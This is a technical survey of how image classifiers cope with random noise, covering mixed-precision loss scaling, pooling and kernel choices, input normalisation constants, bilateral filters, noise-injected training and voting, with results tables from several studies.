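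Too large a factor causes overflow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example $S = 2^{15}$, which pushes any gradient above 2 past the float16 limit. The usual procedure therefore adjusts $S$ during training. After each backward pass, the program checks the gradients for infinity and NaN. If it finds any, it skips the update and lowers $S$. After enough clean steps, it raises $S$ again. Noise that makes gradients 3,500 times larger would cause about 12 skipped steps if $S$ had been as large as possible and halves each time. Narang and colleagues advise dividing by $S$ before any clipping, so that the clipping threshold does not have to change with $S$. They also keep a float32 copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in float16.

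Float16 training can be stable on clean pictures. Narang and colleagues trained six CNNs on ImageNet with float16 activations and gradients and float32 master weights, and none needed loss scaling. ResNet-50 reached 76.0% accuracy, against 75.9% in float32. An object detector diverged without loss scaling because its gradients were too small for float16, and multiplying the loss by 8 fixed this.

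Skipping steps works only if the overflow is in the backward pass. If the noisy activations themselves exceed 65,504, lowering $S$ does not help, and the program skips every step while $S$ shrinks towards zero. Batch normalisation can cause another problem, because it usually updates its stored mean and variance during the forward pass, before the program checks the gradients. One infinite activation can leave NaN in those stored values even if the optimiser skips the step. The network then continues to train normally with batch statistics but gives NaN for every test picture. Switching to bfloat16 avoids most of this because it has nearly the same range as float32, but it is less precise than float16, with rounding errors of up to 0.4%.

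These measures cannot recover a label that the noise has already hidden, so a noise experiment needs a check that distinguishes the two failures. *DeepLocalize* (2021), a tool for finding neural network faults, tests the layer outputs, loss and accuracy for NaN and infinity during training. According to its description, the training data may already contain NaN. The location of the first bad value is usually the best clue to the cause, and that value is often an infinity rather than NaN. In *debug mnist*, for example, a search for NaN alone would have pointed to the multiplication, one operation after the logarithm that caused the problem.

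## Filtering noise in the first layers: kernels, pooling and resolution

A classifier keeps more of its accuracy on noisy images if its first layers remove some of the noise. They can do this because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while independent noise differs from pixel to pixel. Averaging a few neighbouring pixels therefore cancels much of the noise and changes most of the picture only slightly, though it blurs fine detail.

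### Averages and maxima of noisy pixels

Suppose a window of $k$ by $k$ pixels has clean values $S_i$ and independent noise $n_i$ of level $\sigma$. The average of the window is off by the average of the $k^2$ noise values. Variances of independent numbers add up, so the variance of this error is

$$\frac{1}{k^4}\cdot k^2\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2},$$

and its standard deviation is $\sigma/k$. Averaging over 2 by 2 pixels halves the noise, and averaging over 4 by 4 leaves a quarter of it. The mean error is zero.

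Max pooling favours pixels that the noise has made brighter. If $i^*$ is the brightest clean pixel, the noisy maximum is at least $S_{i^*} + n_{i^*}$, which is $S_{i^*}$ on average. The noisy maximum is therefore too high on average, never too low. In a flat 2-by-2 window, where all four clean values are equal, it is too high by $\sigma M$, where $M$ is the largest of four Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All four lie below $t$ with probability $\Phi(t)^4$, so

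$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} t\cdot 4\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi(t)^3\,dt \approx 1.03,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. The maximum is thus too high by about one whole noise level. It also varies around that value with a standard deviation of $0.70\sigma$, compared with $0.5\sigma$ for the average. Kim and colleagues give the figures for larger flat windows, with $\sigma = 1$:

| Window | Mean squared error, average | Bias, maximum | Mean squared error, maximum |
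|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| 3 × 3 | 0.11 | 1.49 | 2.56 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.06 | 1.77 | 3.41 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 4.72 |

The bias in the maximum varies across the picture, so the next layer cannot remove it by subtracting a constant. When one pixel is much brighter than its neighbours, noise almost never changes which pixel is brightest, so the maximum has almost no bias and an error of $\sigma$. Noise therefore brightens flat areas but leaves isolated bright spots about as bright as before, which lowers the contrast between them.

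A small squared error doesn't guarantee a more useful output, though. The table shows how well each kind of pooling distinguishes a flat window, in which every pixel is 0.5, from two others when $\sigma = 0.1$. The measure is the difference between the pooled values divided by the standard deviation of the noise in that difference.

| Window to distinguish from the flat one | Average pooling | Max pooling |
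|---|---|---|
| All four pixels at 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| One pixel at 0.9, three at 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Average pooling works better for broad differences, and max pooling for a single bright pixel. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, illustrates the same trade-off with images. Average pooling smooths an ordinary grey photograph but fades the thin edges in a filtered version of it, while max pooling strengthens those edges but degrades the photograph. The better choice for a noisy image therefore depends on what the first feature maps contain, and only experiments can determine which it is.

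### Two theorems on kernels and resolution

A convolution in the stem also takes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. Independent noise of level $\sigma$ gives each output a noise variance of $\gamma\sigma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the sum of the squared weights in the kernel. If all $k^2$ weights equal $1/k^2$, then $\gamma = 1/k^2$, as for average pooling. Kim and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ is at most $C/k^2$, with a constant $C$, for any family of low-pass kernels. These are kernels that let broad patterns through and weaken fine ones. The exact condition is that the response to a pattern of spatial frequency $r$ is at most

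$$(1 + \beta k r)^{-1-\delta}$$

for some positive constants $\beta$ and $\delta$. Doubling the width of such a kernel cuts the noise variance to about a quarter.

Under their theorem on resolution, shrinking a picture by a factor $s$, after a blur of matching width, makes the noise variance of each remaining pixel proportional to $1/s^2$. Going from 384 by 384 pixels to 224 by 224, a factor of 1.71, leaves about 34% of the variance, or 58% of the standard deviation.

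Trained kernels may not be low-pass. The weights of an edge detector, for example, sum to roughly zero, so it removes the broad pattern and keeps the fine differences. Kim and colleagues checked their condition on uniform and Gaussian kernels, not on trained ones. Also, $\gamma$ doesn't account for the signal. Doubling every weight quadruples $\gamma$ but doubles both the signal and the noise. The resolution theorem assumes that the noise is added before the picture is shrunk. Noise added afterwards has the same level per pixel at both sizes, and the paper's description of its experiments doesn't make clear which order was used.

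### Ranks and accuracies of 1,174 models

Kim and colleagues took their 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a public library. They added noise with $\sigma$ between 0.2 and 0.44 to the ImageNet pictures, at test time only. They then compared each model's accuracy rank on clean pictures with its rank on noisy ones. A rank difference of −100 means the model moved up 100 places with noise.

Many of the comparisons involve vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the picture into square patches and turn each into a list of numbers, using a convolution with a kernel as large as the patch. Models with larger patches were more robust by rank difference. ViT-Base, a medium-sized model, gained 506 places with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The accuracies for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels give a different impression. "21k" marks models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

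| ViT-Base | Clean | Noisy | Points lost | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 16 | 79.15% | 62.21% | 16.9 | −375 |
| Patch 32 | 74.90% | 58.44% | 16.5 | −506 |
| Patch 8, 21k | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.3 | −27 |
| Patch 16, 21k | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 | −65 |
| Patch 32, 21k | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.4 | −327 |

The model that gained 506 places was still less accurate in noise than the same design with smaller patches. The paper's main table has seven pairs of models that differ only in patch size (16 or 32), and the patch 16 model was more accurate in noise in all seven. The patch 32 model lost fewer points in four pairs and more in three. In both pairs that compare patch 8 with patch 16, the patch 8 model lost fewer points and was more accurate in noise.

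The measure goes wrong because it depends on where a model starts. A model in 1,075th place has over a thousand others to overtake, while one in tenth place has nine. Kim and colleagues defend it with a straight-line model, in which accuracy at noise strength $\tau$ is $p_i - \rho_i\tau$. Here $p_i$ is the clean accuracy of model $i$ and $\rho_i$ the rate at which it loses accuracy. Model $i$ then overtakes a model $j$ with higher clean accuracy only if it loses accuracy more slowly, and it does so at

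$$\tau = \frac{p_j - p_i}{\rho_j - \rho_i}.$$

That is correct for any single overtaking, but the number of overtakings also depends on how many fragile models were just ahead. In the 21k pair, patch 32 lost accuracy faster than patch 16 but gained five times as many places. Kim and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing pairs of designs, which is how it is used here.

Larger models lost less accuracy in noise. Among the 21k models with patch 16 at 224 pixels, the tiny version lost 35.1 points, the small one 19.0, the base one 13.3 and the large one 9.2. These losses contradict the paper's conclusion that patch size and resolution mattered significantly more than model size, although the models' rank differences, from −65 to −165, show no pattern by size. Training also mattered a great deal. ViT-Base with patch 16 at 224 pixels scored between 57.1% and 74.5% in noise, depending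 on how its makers had trained it.

Patch 32 probably does badly partly because it discards too much. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, and ViT-Base turns it into 768 numbers, so it could in principle keep everything. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, which the same model also reduces to 768, losing some of the picture along with the noise. A model with small patches can still average over several of them in later layers.

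The finding on resolution has much stronger support. The first ViT-Base in the table lost 16.9 points of accuracy to noise at 224 pixels and 20.9 at 384, where it fell from 81.10% to 60.23%. The main table has twelve such pairs, two of which compare 256 pixels with 384. In all twelve, the model lost more points at the higher resolution. It was also less accurate on noisy pictures at that resolution in nine pairs, although it was more accurate on clean pictures in all twelve.

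In the same results, the best model in the main table kept 77.5% accuracy at noise levels of at least 0.2, far above the chance accuracy of 0.1%.

### ResNet-50 with different stems

Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on photographs of pets, general objects, aircraft, birds and cars. They changed one part of the design at a time and added noise with $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 0.22 at test time. Larger stem kernels and smaller input images both raised accuracy on the noisy images. These results are better evidence for large kernels than the ViT ranks, because they measure accuracy. They also suggest that a wide kernel helps when the network applies it at many overlapping positions, unlike a ViT, whose patches don't overlap.

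The kinds of pooling often differed greatly in accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 has a max pooling layer in its stem, which Kim and colleagues replaced with average pooling or with a layer that keeps one fixed pixel from each window. The table gives test accuracy in noise, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | Max pooling | Fixed pixel | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
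| Caltech-101 (objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling beat max pooling on all five datasets. The gap was 15.8 points on aircraft, but on birds it was smaller than the variation between runs. For ResNet-50-D, a ResNet-50 variant with three small convolutions in the stem, switching from max to average pooling changed accuracy on clean images by only −1.6 to +1.1 points. Its accuracy on noisy aircraft images rose from 31.5% to 44.8%. Using average pooling in all the later downsampling layers as well made almost no further difference.

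The squared errors only partly explain these results. In a flat 3-by-3 window, a fixed pixel has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$ and the maximum has one of $2.56\sigma^2$, so the fixed pixel should have beaten max pooling, but it did so on only two of the five datasets. Most of the maximum's squared error comes from a steady bias, which later layers can presumably correct in part. The maximum's standard deviation is only $0.60\sigma$, compared with $\sigma$ for a single pixel.

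### The constants that rescale the pixels

Before the first layer, most classifiers subtract a constant $m$ from each pixel and divide by another constant $s$, with separate values for red, green and blue. Many ordinary ViTs use the Inception constants, where $s = 0.5$. CLIP, a family of models pretrained to match pictures with captions, uses values of $s$ from 0.26 to 0.28. Dividing by $s$ raises noise of level 0.1 in the picture to 0.2 with the Inception constants and to about 0.37 with CLIP's.

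If the rest of the network can enlarge a change in its input by at most a factor $L$, the whole system can enlarge a change in the pixels by at most

$$\frac{L}{s_{\min}},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three constants. For equal $L$, this limit is $0.5/0.261 = 1.91$ times as high with CLIP's constants. Kim and colleagues consider this the main reason why CLIP models are vulnerable to noise.

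The limit can't establish that by itself, because dividing by a smaller number enlarges the image and the noise equally. A network with proportionally smaller weights in its stem would compute the same function with a smaller $L$. The evidence that CLIP models are vulnerable also depends partly on ranks. Four ViT-Base models with CLIP pretraining fell by 74 to 158 places, while four with ordinary supervised training rose by 65 to 375. But their average losses were similar, at 16.5 points for the CLIP models and 15.4 for the others. The CLIP models had started near the top of the ranking, where they could fall much further than they could rise.

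Kim and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by fine-tuning pretrained models on the pet photographs and changing only the constants. A CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned pictures, scored 54.0% in noise with CLIP's constants and 75.6% with the Inception ones, and its clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 92.8%. But a supervised ViT improved only from 88.2% to 89.2% in noise, although its theoretical limit changed by the same factor of 1.91. The benefit therefore depends on the model's starting weights. CLIP's weights were learned from inputs with strong contrast, so the larger constants may help by making the model respond less strongly to every pixel at the start of fine-tuning.

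### A first layer with max pooling

A first layer that works well against noise can also contain max pooling. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, designed one mainly to resist adversarial perturbations. In ResNet-20, they enlarged the first kernels from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 pixels, raised their number from 16 to 256, and added max pooling over 5-by-5 windows. The pooling window moves one pixel at a time, so the feature map doesn't shrink. They trained these networks on clean images, and their tests included Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.063$.

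| Network and dataset | Clean, original | Clean, new layer | Noisy, original | Noisy, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 83.1% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 44.1% | 80.2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 80.4% | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 54.9% | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 51.1% | 58.2% |

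Four of the five networks became more accurate on noisy pictures, EfficientNet-B0 by 36 points. All five lost 5 to 16 points of accuracy on clean pictures, so the new layer helps only if the pictures are noisy. VGG16 became less accurate on noisy pictures too, but Suresh and colleagues had removed its five max pooling layers to make room for the new layer, so the two versions of VGG16 differ in more than the first layer.

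They chose max pooling based on a test with adversarial perturbations of at most 1/255 per pixel. Max pooling alone raised the accuracy of ResNet-20 from 27.2% to 45.4%. Large kernels alone raised it to 45.5%, extra kernels alone to 29.9%, and all three together to 59.9%. These tests compare max pooling with no pooling, not with average pooling, so they don't conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues.

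Other studies of adversarial perturbations fit the same order. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) reports lower accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when convolutions that skip positions replace max pooling. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) compares average and max pooling directly. In a ResNet-18 with enlarged feature maps, average pooling gave 55.4% accuracy under attack and max pooling 52.9%, with clean accuracies of 84.1% and 81.1%. With the original, smaller feature maps, the choice made little difference. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can change the maximum of a 2-by-2 window by up to $\epsilon$ but the average by at most $\epsilon/2$.

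Suresh and colleagues also varied the size of the max pooling window for ResNet-20. At $\sigma = 0.063$, accuracy was 81.6% with 2-by-2 windows, 80.1% with 3-by-3 and 79.5% with 5-by-5. Clean accuracy fell even more as the windows grew, from 86.7% to 83.3%, so noise lowered accuracy by 5.0 points with the smallest window and 3.8 with the largest. The larger windows therefore hurt mainly because they lose detail, rather than because the bias of the maximum grows.

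The evidence for using more kernels is mixed. Increasing the number of kernels from 64 to 256 raised the accuracy of Suresh's ResNet-20 in noise from 77.3% to 79.5%. But Kim and colleagues tested two variants of ResNet-50 that differed only in the width of their stems, and the one with twice as many kernels scored 5.5% on noisy images of aircraft, while the narrower one scored 26.1%. They don't report the accuracy of these variants on clean images, so the wider one may simply have learned badly.

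To show that their layer removes noise, Suresh and colleagues compare the features of clean and perturbed pictures and divide the difference by the peak brightness of the input. A layer that merely shrinks all its outputs would also do well on this measure. The accuracies are more convincing, and they also show the layer's limits. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, ResNet-20 scored below 1%, and on ImageNet the layer gave no useful protection unless the network also trained on adversarial perturbations.

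### Bilateral filters

A bilateral filter smooths a picture but tries to spare its edges. It replaces each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $q$:

$$I'(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q I(q)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{|I(p)-I(q)|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

where $W_p$ is the sum of the weights. The $\sigma_s$ term favours nearby pixels and the $\sigma_r$ term favours pixels of similar brightness. With $\sigma_r = 0.1$, a neighbour that differs by 0.05 keeps 88% of its weight, while one across an edge of height 0.5 keeps almost nothing. The filter can tell noise from edges only by size. At $\sigma = 0.17$, two neighbours in a flat grey area typically differ by 0.24, which leaves a weight of about 5%, so the filter treats much of the noise as edges.

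In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) put a bilateral filter in front of EfficientNet-B0 and applied it ten times to each CIFAR-10 picture, in both training and testing. In other versions, they added Gaussian noise of level 0.18 to every picture, either without the filter or before it. They tested all versions on pictures with Gaussian noise of level 0.17 and on adversarial perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel.

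| Version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 74.5% | 31.9% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| Added noise | 68.5% | 61.3% | 25.5% |
| Added noise, then filter | 67.9% | 59.6% | 36.5% |

Against random noise, the filter nearly doubled the plain network's accuracy and worked about as well as training with noise, even though the network using it had trained on noise-free pictures. Combining the filter with noise training didn't improve accuracy further. The "supralinear" effect in the title, where the combination gains more than the sum of its parts, appeared only against adversarial perturbations. Repeating the filter made no noticeable difference in random noise, so one pass would be enough.

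The plain network's 74.5% accuracy is low for this design, which reached 92.3% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures in experiments by Suresh and colleagues. A better-trained network might gain less from the filter, or lose more.

### Lost detail

All these filters discard fine patterns along with the noise. In the extreme case, alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide become uniform grey when averaged over 2 by 2 pixels, and no later layer can recover them. How much this matters depends on the size of the picture. On CIFAR-10, where a whole animal may be 20 pixels wide, the bilateral filter of Stalder and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. On ImageNet10, a set of larger pictures in ten classes, a stronger version of the filter reduced it by 1.2 points. The kind of task presumably matters too. Telling a cat from a lorry requires less detail than telling two species of sparrow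 apart, and average pooling helped the standard ResNet-50 least on the bird dataset.

A filter that is always on also lowers accuracy when there is no noise to remove. ResNet-20 with the new first layer of Suresh and colleagues scored 8 points lower than the original on clean pictures and 5 points higher at $\sigma = 0.063$. The filter starts to improve accuracy somewhere between these two noise levels.

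### Why filtering cannot remove weight noise

Noise in the weights enters at every layer, so most of it arises after the stem has done its filtering. Pooling in the later layers doesn't remove it either. A convolution uses the same kernel at every position, so an error $\delta_j$ in one of its weights recurs across the whole feature map. The resulting error at position $u$ is

$$\sum_j \delta_j\, x(u+j),$$

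which is nearly the same for neighbouring positions wherever the input $x$ is smooth. An average over several nearly equal errors is no smaller than one of them. Independent activation noise is different at every position, so average pooling does reduce it.

*Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) reports simulations of a network with one convolutional layer and one pooling layer. Average pooling greatly reduced uncorrelated noise, which differs from unit to unit. The paper concludes overall that pooling makes no essential difference to correlated noise, which the units share, although both average and max pooling reduced it when it was additive.

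Larger kernels can even make weight noise worse, because they have more weights. Consider a kernel that averages $k$ by $k$ grey pixels, with pixel noise of level $\sigma_x$ and independent noise of level $\sigma_w$ on each weight. If the mean squared value of the noisy pixels is $q$, the variance of the output error is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{k^2} + k^2\sigma_w^2\,q.$$

A wider kernel reduces the pixel noise but increases the weight noise, and the total noise is smallest at $k^2 = \sigma_x/(\sigma_w\sqrt{q})$. With $\sigma_x = 0.1$, $\sigma_w = 0.01$ and $q = 0.25$, the best width is between 4 and 5 pixels. A 4-by-4 kernel reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.032, while a 16-by-16 kernel reduces it only to 0.08. With exact weights, the 16-by-16 kernel would reduce it to 0.006.

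## Training with noise inside the network

Noise-injected training adds random noise inside the network while it learns, which favours weights that still give the right label when noise is present. Filters in the first layers can do little about noise that enters later, and they also blur clean pictures.

### The training step

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, describe the procedure for a network with noise before every convolution. Each step goes as follows:

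1. Take some training pictures with their labels.
2. Draw new random numbers for every place where noise enters.
3. Run the network forwards with this noise and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate through the same noisy network, treating the random numbers as constants.
5. Update the weights, throw the random numbers away and start again.

The noise is different at every step, so the network can't memorise it. Over many steps, the updates lower the loss averaged over both the pictures and the noise:

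$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{n}\, L(\theta; x, y, n).$$

If the noise is on the weights, the update applies to the clean weights, as in the experiments of Orvieto and colleagues.

The method needs no extra passes through the network, but the gradient varies more from step to step. Qin and Vucinic (2018) found in *Noisy Computations during Inference* that a CNN for MNIST generally learned more slowly with stronger noise at a fixed learning rate.

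### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

A second-order expansion shows what small noise on the pixels does to training. For one picture $x$ and one draw of noise $n$,

$$L(x+n) \approx L(x) + n\cdot\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{\mathsf T} H n,$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. Different pixels have independent noise, so only the diagonal of $H$ survives in the last term:

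$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+n) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

In a ReLU network, each logit $z_k$ is a linear function of the pixels within a small region around the picture, with some slope $g_k$. All the curvature then comes from the softmax, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2} = \sum_k p_k\,\|g_k - \bar g\|^2, \qquad \bar g = \sum_k p_k\, g_k.$$

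Training with noise therefore penalises logits that respond differently to the same change in the pixels. With two classes, the sum is $p(1-p)\|g_1-g_2\|^2$. If $\|g_1-g_2\| = 10$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the right class has a probability of 0.9, the penalty adds 0.045 to a loss of 0.105. At a probability of 0.99, it adds 0.005 to a loss of 0.010.

Flatter logits also move the decision boundary farther from the picture. With two classes, the distance to the boundary is $r = (z_1 - z_2)/\|g_1-g_2\|$. Halving the slopes without changing the logits therefore doubles $r$ and lowers the error rate $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$.

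Liu and colleagues use the same expansion for noise inside the network. They conclude that noise penalises the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the loss to the change in its input. That doesn't follow in general, because a steep straight line has a large Lipschitz constant but no curvature for the noise to penalise. With cross-entropy the two are connected, because the softmax turns the slopes of the logits into curvature of the loss. The expansion holds only for small noise, because stronger noise carries the picture across many points where a ReLU switches on or off and the slopes change.

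### Perceptrons trained on unrecognisable pictures

Networks can also learn from training pictures that contain far more noise than this expansion allows. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They replaced each pixel, with probability $p$, by a random number between 0 and 1, and kept the labels correct. At $p = 0.8$, the root-mean-square change to a black or white pixel is 0.52.

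At $p = 0.75$, people can hardly recognise the pictures, but the networks reached 80% to 90% accuracy on MNIST and 70% to 80% on the other two datasets. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was about 70% or more on all three. Accuracy fell to the chance level of 10% only as $p$ approached 1.

These accuracies are for clean test pictures, so they measure how well a network can learn from noisy examples, not how well it copes with noise at test time. In a second experiment on MNIST, Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test pictures. Whatever the corruption in training, accuracy was highest on clean test pictures. For a given amount of corruption in the test pictures, the most accurate network was one that had trained with about the same amount.

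A network can learn from such pictures because noise averages out over many examples. MNIST has about 6,000 training pictures of each digit, and averaging them reduces the noise in each pixel to about 0.004. If a pixel is 0.3 brighter on average for one digit than for the others, making 90% of the pixels random reduces that difference to 0.03, which is still about seven times the remaining noise.

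Tahmassebpur and colleagues prove that very wide networks rely on exactly these averages when the corruption is heavy. An infinitely wide MLP trained with squared error gives class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} \Theta(x, \tilde x_\alpha)\,\big[\Theta^{-1}\big]_{\alpha\beta}\; y_{i\beta},$$

where $\tilde x_\alpha$ is a corrupted training picture and $y_{i\beta}$ is 1 if picture $\beta$ belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise. The function $\Theta$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of two pictures. Once the pictures are centred and scaled to equal length, it depends only on their overlap, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k x'_k$, where $d$ is the number of pixels.

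Let $\epsilon = 1 - p$ be the share of pixels that survive. The overlap between a clean test picture and a corrupted training picture is $\epsilon$ times the clean overlap, plus a random error of order $1/\sqrt d$. Between two corrupted training pictures, the overlap shrinks by $\epsilon^2$. To first order in $\epsilon$, all training pictures are therefore equally unlike each other, and the inverse kernel $\Theta^{-1}$ treats them all the same way. The score then simply adds up the test picture's similarity to every member of the class:

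$$f_i(x) \approx \text{const} + B\,\frac{\epsilon N}{C}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,x\cdot(\bar x_i - \bar x)\right] + A\sqrt{\frac{N}{C\,d}}\;\xi_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pictures, $C$ the number of classes, $\bar x_i$ the average clean picture of class $i$, $\bar x$ the average of all pictures, and $\xi_i$ a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network's depth and nonlinearity affect only the constants. Apart from the random term, the network picks the class whose average picture overlaps most with the test picture. This is the same as picking the class with the nearest average picture if all the class averages have the same length.

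The squared ratio of signal to noise grows as

$$\epsilon^2\, d\, \frac{N}{C}.$$

Raising the share of replaced pixels from 90% to 97% reduces the ratio by a factor of 11, so a network would need 11 times as many training pictures to compensate. In tests with 2,048 units per layer and 97% replacement, the ratio rose almost exactly in proportion to $N$ and $d$. The fitted exponent was 1.03, close to the theory's prediction of 1.

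Below about 90% replacement, these wide networks began to depart from the averaging rule. The rule also works better on centred images of digits and clothes than on photographs. Averaging thousands of CIFAR-10 dogs in different poses presumably gives little more than a blur, so 70% accuracy at $p = 0.8$ shouldn't be expected on that dataset.

### Noise in every layer, and voting

Qin and Vucinic studied networks that have to run on noisy analog hardware. They added Gaussian noise after every multiplication by a weight matrix and tested every combination of training and test noise between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The table gives the accuracy of a six-layer CNN on MNIST at different levels of test noise. "Noise-trained" is the best accuracy achieved with any level of training noise.

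| Test noise σ | Multiplicative, clean-trained | Multiplicative, noise-trained | Additive, clean-trained | Additive, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.4 | 93.5% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.7% | 94.6% | 80.5% | 99.2% |
| 0.8 | 38.8% | 86.1% | 58.8% | 99.0% |
| 1.0 | 21.1% | 77.7% | 38.7% | 98.4% |

At $\sigma = 1$, the noise is as strong as the signal. The additive result of 98.4% is striking because the network could do little to outweigh the noise with larger activations. Batch normalisation, with its learned scale fixed at 1, came just before the noise in every layer except the last, so the weight growth seen in *Walking Noise* would have helped little. The network more likely learned to spread information over many units, so that later layers could average out the noise.

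Multiplicative noise is harder to overcome in the last layer, where it acts directly on the logits. A random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is negative 16% of the time, which makes a positive logit negative. Even a network that gave the right digit a positive logit and all the others a logit of zero would be right only 84% of the time, and the measured accuracy of 77.7% is not far below that.

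Voting gets around this limit by running the network on the same picture several times, with fresh noise each time, and choosing the most common label. The next table shows the effect at $\sigma = 1$ with multiplicative noise. The CIFAR-10 network is a 40-layer DenseNet, a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers.

| Dataset | No noise | Noise, clean-trained | Noise, noise-trained | Noise-trained, with voting |
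|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 21.1% | 77.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 29.9% | 66.9% | 89.1% |

The often-quoted improvement from 21.1% to 99.5% on MNIST thus combines the effects of training with noise, which added 57 percentage points, and voting, which added another 22. On CIFAR-10, they added 37 and 22 points respectively.

Voting can help this much only if the right label is the most frequent answer for nearly every picture, even though single runs are often wrong. Like averaging, it can't remove errors in the stored weights of an analog chip. Each vote also requires a full run of the network, which reduces the chip's energy savings.

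### Noise as a defence against attackers

Qin and Vucinic tested their networks mainly on random noise. Most other work on noise layers from those years focused on adversarial perturbations, so its main results provide little evidence about random noise.

Random Self-Ensemble, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise before every convolution, in training and at test time. At test time it runs the network several times and adds up the class probabilities, with little further gain beyond about ten runs. Training minimises the average loss of single noisy runs, which is never smaller than the loss of their averaged probabilities:

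$$\mathbb{E}\,[-\log p_y] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}\,[p_y].$$

For example, if two runs assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class, their average loss is 0.65, while the loss for their average probability of 0.6 is 0.51.

Liu and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10 against the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. At one attack strength, accuracy was below 10% for an unprotected VGG network, 48% with the best earlier defence, and 86.1% with Random Self-Ensemble. They also tested random noise without an attack, by adding the noise layers only at test time to a network trained without them. Its accuracy was about 20%, even with averaging over several runs.

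He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose the strength of the noise. In their main version, each weight $w$ becomes

$$\hat w = w + \alpha\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights. The coefficient $\alpha$ is therefore the relative noise level $\rho$ from the growth formula. Each layer has its own $\alpha$, which starts at 0.25 and changes by gradient descent like any weight.

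Ordinary training removes the noise by shrinking $\alpha$ towards zero. The same expansion as for pixels shows that weight noise adds a term proportional to $\alpha^2$ to the average loss, and gradient descent reduces this term because it is normally positive near a minimum. To prevent this, He and colleagues combined the noise with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from perturbed pictures. The table shows results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The attack follows the gradient for seven steps and changes each pixel by at most 8/255.

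| Training | Largest α in any layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.009 | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, perturbations computed without the noise | 5.856 | 71.0% | 18.1% |
| Adversarial, perturbations computed with the noise | 0.771 | 84.9% | 45.9% |

In the third version, the noise stayed strong mainly in the first few layers. Most of the protection came from adversarial training, since the learned noise added only 6.8 points under attack and 1.1 points on clean pictures. One possible reason $\alpha$ doesn't vanish is that adversarial perturbations are fragile, so a little noise in the network lowers the loss on perturbed pictures.

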